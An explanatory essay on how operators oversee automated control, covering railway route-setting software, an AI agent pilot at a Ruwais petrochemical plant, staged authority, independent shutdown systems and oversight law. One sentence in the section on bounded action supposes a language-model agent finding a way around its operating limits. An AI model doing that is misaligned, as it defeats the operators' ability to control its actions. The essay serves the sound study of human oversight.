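Flight-control protections intervene only when an aircraft nears its limits. In some control rooms, software runs the process all day, and operators step in when they disagree with it. British railway signalling has worked this way for decades, using software that follows rules written by engineers. Refineries and chemical plants are starting to try it with AI agents, which choose and carry out actions by themselves.

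### Automatic route setting on British railways

Before a train can cross a junction, a signaller has to set its route by moving the points and clearing the signals. On parts of the British network, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does this instead. It follows the timetable, and when trains run late it uses algorithms to decide which should go first. The signaller monitors its choices and tries to minimise delays. ARS is on the fourth step of authority because it acts unless the signaller overrides it.

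A signaller can switch Automatic Route Setting (ARS) off completely, switch it off for one section of track, or set a route manually before ARS does. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, report that signallers rarely switch it off completely, and usually only during extreme disruption, but often use the other two methods. ARS does not display which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict its choice from experience.

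A bad decision by automatic route setting (ARS) normally causes a delay rather than a collision, because a separate system, the interlocking, blocks any route that conflicts with one already set, whether ARS or the signaller requests it. Signallers therefore trust ARS mainly to keep trains running on time.

### What signallers did while the software worked

Balfe and her colleagues watched signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They observed each workstation three times, always from 4:30 to 6:00 pm, and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The 24 observations covered 21 people, all of whom had used ARS for at least five years. "Quiet time" in the table means anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea.

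| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

Most interventions took about eight seconds, so 9 per cent of a 90-minute session amounts to about 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. Although the timetabled traffic was almost identical each time, signallers at the same workstation intervened at very different rates, and one chose not to use ARS at all.

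Signallers sat back from the screens for more than half of their monitoring time. They often intervened after sitting back, so they were probably still taking in information. None of them left the workstation for more than three minutes. Balfe and her colleagues suggest that experts save effort by watching closely only when they expect to have to make a decision. This is a more favourable view of relaxed monitoring than research on complacency usually takes, but the researchers could not tell how much signallers noticed while sitting back.

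### Why understanding mattered

The signallers also rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Overall, they were neutral on "I trust ARS", though three strongly disagreed. They all agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Nearly all of them still left ARS on and overruled it in places, although Lee and Moray's account of trust and self-confidence implies that they should have preferred to work by hand. Most laboratory experiments do not offer the option of leaving automation on and overruling it in places.

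The researchers excluded repeat observations and two disrupted sessions, which left 19 signallers. To see how attitudes related to behaviour, they compared the eight who intervened least, relative to others at the same workstation, with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least gave higher ratings for understanding how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also trusted it more overall and were more confident that it would work as it should. Those who intervened most were more likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was.

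Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. Their study gives better evidence that understanding matters than that it matters more than the other two. All the signallers used the same dependable system, so its reliability could hardly explain differences between them. Laboratory experiments find large effects of reliability because researchers vary it. Reliability may determine whether operators accept a system at all, and understanding helps explain why some of them intervene less than others.

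The groups were also small. If the researchers compared all 19 statements for monitoring, intervention and quiet time, they made 57 comparisons, about three of which would be significant by chance alone. They found nine significant differences, seven of them for intervention. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, but it is less certain which attitudes matter most.

The questionnaire also asked signallers how well they felt they understood ARS, without testing whether they could predict its actions. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its intended actions, although it does not indicate which route it will set. Some of their answers may therefore reflect a generally good opinion of the system. A better test would be to stop the display, ask the signaller what ARS will do next, and compare the answer with what it does.

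The researchers classed interventions as disuse but did not record which ones were necessary. A signaller who intervenes early, knowing that ARS copes badly with late trains, may have well-calibrated trust. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although trains were running smoothly on both days, so attitudes cannot explain all the variation.

### The AI agent at Ruwais

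Borouge, a petrochemical company, has tested a system with similar authority at its plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, says an AI agent there identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself "with minimal operator oversight". The article calls this closed-loop operation, meaning the software measures and adjusts the process without a person in between. The article comes from Honeywell, the industrial automation company that ran the pilot with Borouge.

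The companies held trials in 2025, and Borouge announced a successful proof of concept in January 2026, according to Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry-first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026). Borouge said the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, reduce downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* attributes the same figures to Borouge's press release. These figures are projections from a trial, not measured results.

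Honeywell has since turned the technology into a product called Experion Cognition. According to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward "autonomous control rooms" with Borouge Pilot* (2026), the company claims that early pilots could predict abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm, and it plans to start selling the product in the third quarter of 2026. The extra time would help operators, but warnings that early could also bring more false alarms.

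Neither an independent assessment of the pilot nor any data from the operators who worked alongside the agent seems to be public. Ford does not say how many situations the agent corrected, how many of those corrections were necessary, or how often an operator stopped it. "Minimal oversight" could mean that operators trusted the agent, that they had no time to check it, or that their managers had told them not to intervene.

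The product may also leave each operator less time to check the agent's decisions. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* lists a wider scope of responsibilities for the operator among the product's benefits, and an operator who supervises twice as much of the plant has half as much time for each decision. A company that widens operators' responsibilities before it knows how often the agent is wrong may lose the checks it needs to find out.

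### Extending authority in steps

Ford recommends that plants first use AI to support decisions operators already make, then give it more responsibility as it proves reliable. A more cautious approach would run the agent silently before that. The table lists four steps and the evidence that should justify each.

| Step | What the agent does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records what it would have done, without showing the operators | Good results on past data and in a simulator, and no connection that lets it send commands |
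| Advice | Displays its proposals | Silent proposals that engineers judge correct, including during disturbances |
| Action after approval | Prepares an action and waits for consent | Operators who accept its good advice and reject its bad advice |
| Bounded action | Acts by itself within fixed limits, and the operator can stop or reverse it | Very few harmful proposals, and operators who can stop a wrong action in time |

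Silent running is safe, but it cannot show whether the agent is right. If the agent would have reduced the flow and the operator raised the temperature instead, nobody can observe what the agent's choice would have done. Engineers have to review such disagreements or replay them in a simulator. Counting how often the agent agrees with the operators would penalise it whenever its choice was better than theirs.

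When the agent starts giving advice, the plant also has to find out how its operators respond, but they may already have formed opinions of it. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University on energy control rooms, suggests that people begin to calibrate their trust before a system is in use. Its three interviews are only tentative evidence, but the finding is consistent with the experiments in which a description of a system changed how far people followed it.

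A high approval rate is poor evidence that the agent is good or the operator careful. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are wrong. An operator who checks every proposal perfectly will approve 98 per cent of them, and one who approves everything without reading will approve 100 per cent. The useful figure is how many of the 20 wrong proposals an operator rejects. In a live plant there may be too few errors to measure this, so trainers would have to insert wrong proposals into simulator exercises.

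A plant needs a long record of the agent's actions before letting it act alone. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of those actions is harmful, it would need about 3,000 consecutive actions without harm. An agent that makes ten routine adjustments a day would reach that number in 300 days, but one that responds to an unusual fault once a week would need nearly 60 years. Experience in the plant can therefore justify letting the agent make routine adjustments alone, but the case for letting it act alone in emergencies has to rest largely on simulation. Ford mentions using digital twins, which are software models of a plant, to test changes before they reach live operations. These tests depend on the model's accuracy, which may be lowest in the rare conditions that matter most.

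The limits on a bounded agent should cover which equipment it may adjust, how far, how fast and how often. Limiting the size of each action is not enough, because repeated actions can add up, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX's trim software. If the agent is built on a language model, operators also have to trust it to stay within these limits when it could find a way around them.

Increasing an agent's authority in steps can also mislead operators. They may come to trust an agent over months of advice in easy situations, and then see it given authority to handle disturbances, where it is less reliable. The signallers seem to have judged ARS separately in the two conditions, since they rated it highly in normal running and poorly in disruption, but they had years of experience with a system whose rules stayed much the same. If a supplier retrains an agent, part of the record that justified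 its authority no longer applies, and the plant should reduce that authority by one step until the new version has been tested.

### Why the shutdown system stays separate

Hazardous plants normally have an emergency shutdown system that is separate from the software that runs the process. It has its own sensors, computer and valves, and follows a few fixed rules, such as closing the fuel supply when pressure passes a limit. An AI agent would replace or direct part of the ordinary control system. The shutdown system would stay as it is and would overrule the agent.

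The main reason is that two systems protect much better if they fail independently. Suppose the control system makes a dangerous mistake once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. But suppose the systems share a sensor, and one in ten of the control system's dangerous mistakes comes from a fault that also stops the shutdown system from responding. Both would then fail together about once in 90 years. Letting the agent run the shutdown system as well would create many more shared causes of failure.

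Fixed rules also make the shutdown system easier to test. An engineer can raise the pressure reading past the limit and confirm that the valve closes, and next year's test should give the same result. A learned model might respond correctly to the same test but fail when pressure, temperature and flow combine in an unfamiliar way. However, a simple rule cannot recognise a danger its designers did not foresee, and it may stop the plant needlessly. An agent can partly compensate by correcting a disturbance before the process reaches the shutdown limit.

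Because of this separation, an operator has to trust the agent not to waste product or damage equipment, but does not have to rely on it to prevent an explosion. The same is true of ARS and the interlocking. However, the backup can encourage bad habits. If the agent learns that running close to the limit is profitable, or if operators stop checking because they expect the shutdown system to catch any mistake, the plant will depend on its last protection more often than its designers assumed.

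### What operators ask for

The largest collection of operators' own views comes from ships. *How can maritime automation and autonomy be safely implemented?* (*WMU Journal of Maritime Affairs*), by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, analyses free-text answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. It identifies 12 concerns and needs using a topic model, a statistical method that groups answers by the words that tend to occur together. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) lists them with examples.

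Several of the 12 are about keeping people in charge. The officers wanted to be able to override the automation, to keep people on board and to have enough crew for an emergency. One officer asked who would evacuate the passengers. Others of the 12 are about the equipment, such as its reliability, its performance in bad weather, and backup systems that check one another. The officers also asked for systems that are easy to use and for proper training.

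The officers wanted companies to introduce autonomous ships gradually, with crew on board for a long period first. One insisted that safety should be assessed by competent outsiders with a critical view of the companies' proposals. The public accounts of the Ruwais pilot describe gradual introduction but no outside assessment.

Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about their own skills. They feared becoming mentally lazy and too dependent on technology, and one said that crews already expect an alarm for everything. Weaker skills would matter in a crisis. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators were better at assessing situations and avoiding needless interventions. A crew that seldom handles a ship will have fewer chances to gain that experience.

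Despite these answers, officers generally trusted the automation they already had and treated it as an extension of their tools, according to Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026). But they mistrusted future autonomous ships, and the officers most committed to their profession mistrusted them most. The thesis draws on the full survey of 2,016 officers and on interviews and observations aboard highly automated car ferries.

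Hands-on experience seems to explain part of the difference. *Does it do the same as we would?*, a paper on automated shipboard systems, found that seafarers judged a system by comparing it with their own seamanship. Fighter pilots similarly accepted an automatic recovery that flew the manoeuvre they had learned. Officers surveyed about ships that nobody has built yet cannot make this comparison, so their answers are forecasts. They also have jobs to protect, and Aalberg argues that some of the mistrust may come from an unspoken fear that seamanship will count for less. Their concern about who would evacuate a ferry may still be valid, and operators will soon need to address it, because Norway's roads authority has specified minimal human intervention for autonomous ferries on one crossing from autumn 2026.

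### How blame affects overrides

Operators may override a system, or leave it alone, because they expect to be blamed for doing otherwise. The response rule for alarms can show how far this might distort their decisions. Suppose the plant loses 1 unit when the operator stops the agent needlessly, and 20 when the operator lets a wrong action continue. It is then best for the plant if the operator stops the agent whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

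If an operator's managers blame her equally for stopping the agent needlessly and for failing to stop it when she should, it is in her interest to wait until the chance that a stop is needed exceeds 50 per cent. If they overlook needless stops but would dismiss her after an accident, she will stop the agent at the slightest doubt. Her behaviour does not show how much she trusts the agent in either case.

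In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes social workers who face blame for ignoring the data if they override predictive software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing the software's bias if they follow it and it discriminates. The article is a legal argument and does not measure how often anyone overrides. Some doctors who received sepsis alerts had a similar worry about lawsuits.

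Blaming an operator cannot improve her decisions when she had no realistic chance to make a better one. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* points out that an override is only symbolic without the authority, awareness and time to use it. Blaming her for not using it may still lead her to switch the system off in advance next time, or to record her objections to everything it does.

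Htin calls such an operator a "liability sponge" because she absorbs blame for design faults. His main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She had been streaming a television programme, and Htin attributes her distraction to the way attention fades when people monitor a mostly reliable machine. That is a good reason to question the design of the job, but it excuses her less than it would excuse a driver who was watching the road and missed the pedestrian. If operators had no responsibility, they would have less reason to monitor.

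Investigators would judge an operator more fairly by asking what an ordinary, well-trained operator could have noticed and done in the time available. To do this, they would need a record of what the agent displayed, when it acted and what else the operator had to attend to. Stig Ole Johnsen, a safety researcher quoted by Ocean Autonomy, wants investigations to begin with human error instead of ending with it.

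### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, the people overseeing a system must have access to information about its capabilities and limits, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop it or change what it does. Oversight measures must suit the risks and the setting.

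The duty does not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Neither Ruwais nor the British railway is in the EU, so the Act would affect comparable systems only if companies supplied or used them there.

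Htin objects that laws of this kind require a human to be present without ensuring that she can oversee the system. This is only partly fair to the Act, which requires the means to understand and stop the system. But a stop button and a manual could appear to satisfy much of that duty even if the operator had three seconds to act. Saghafian and colleagues add that the operator remains responsible for the outcome even as her involvement and understanding shrink.

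Htin proposes that a company should count as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the work around what people can do. One of his suggestions is to slow decisions down, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. A plant could do the same at the approval step by asking the operator for her own diagnosis before showing her the agent's. This would make it harder to approve proposals without thinking and would record how often she and the agent disagree. It would also take time, so it suits slow disturbances better than emergencies.
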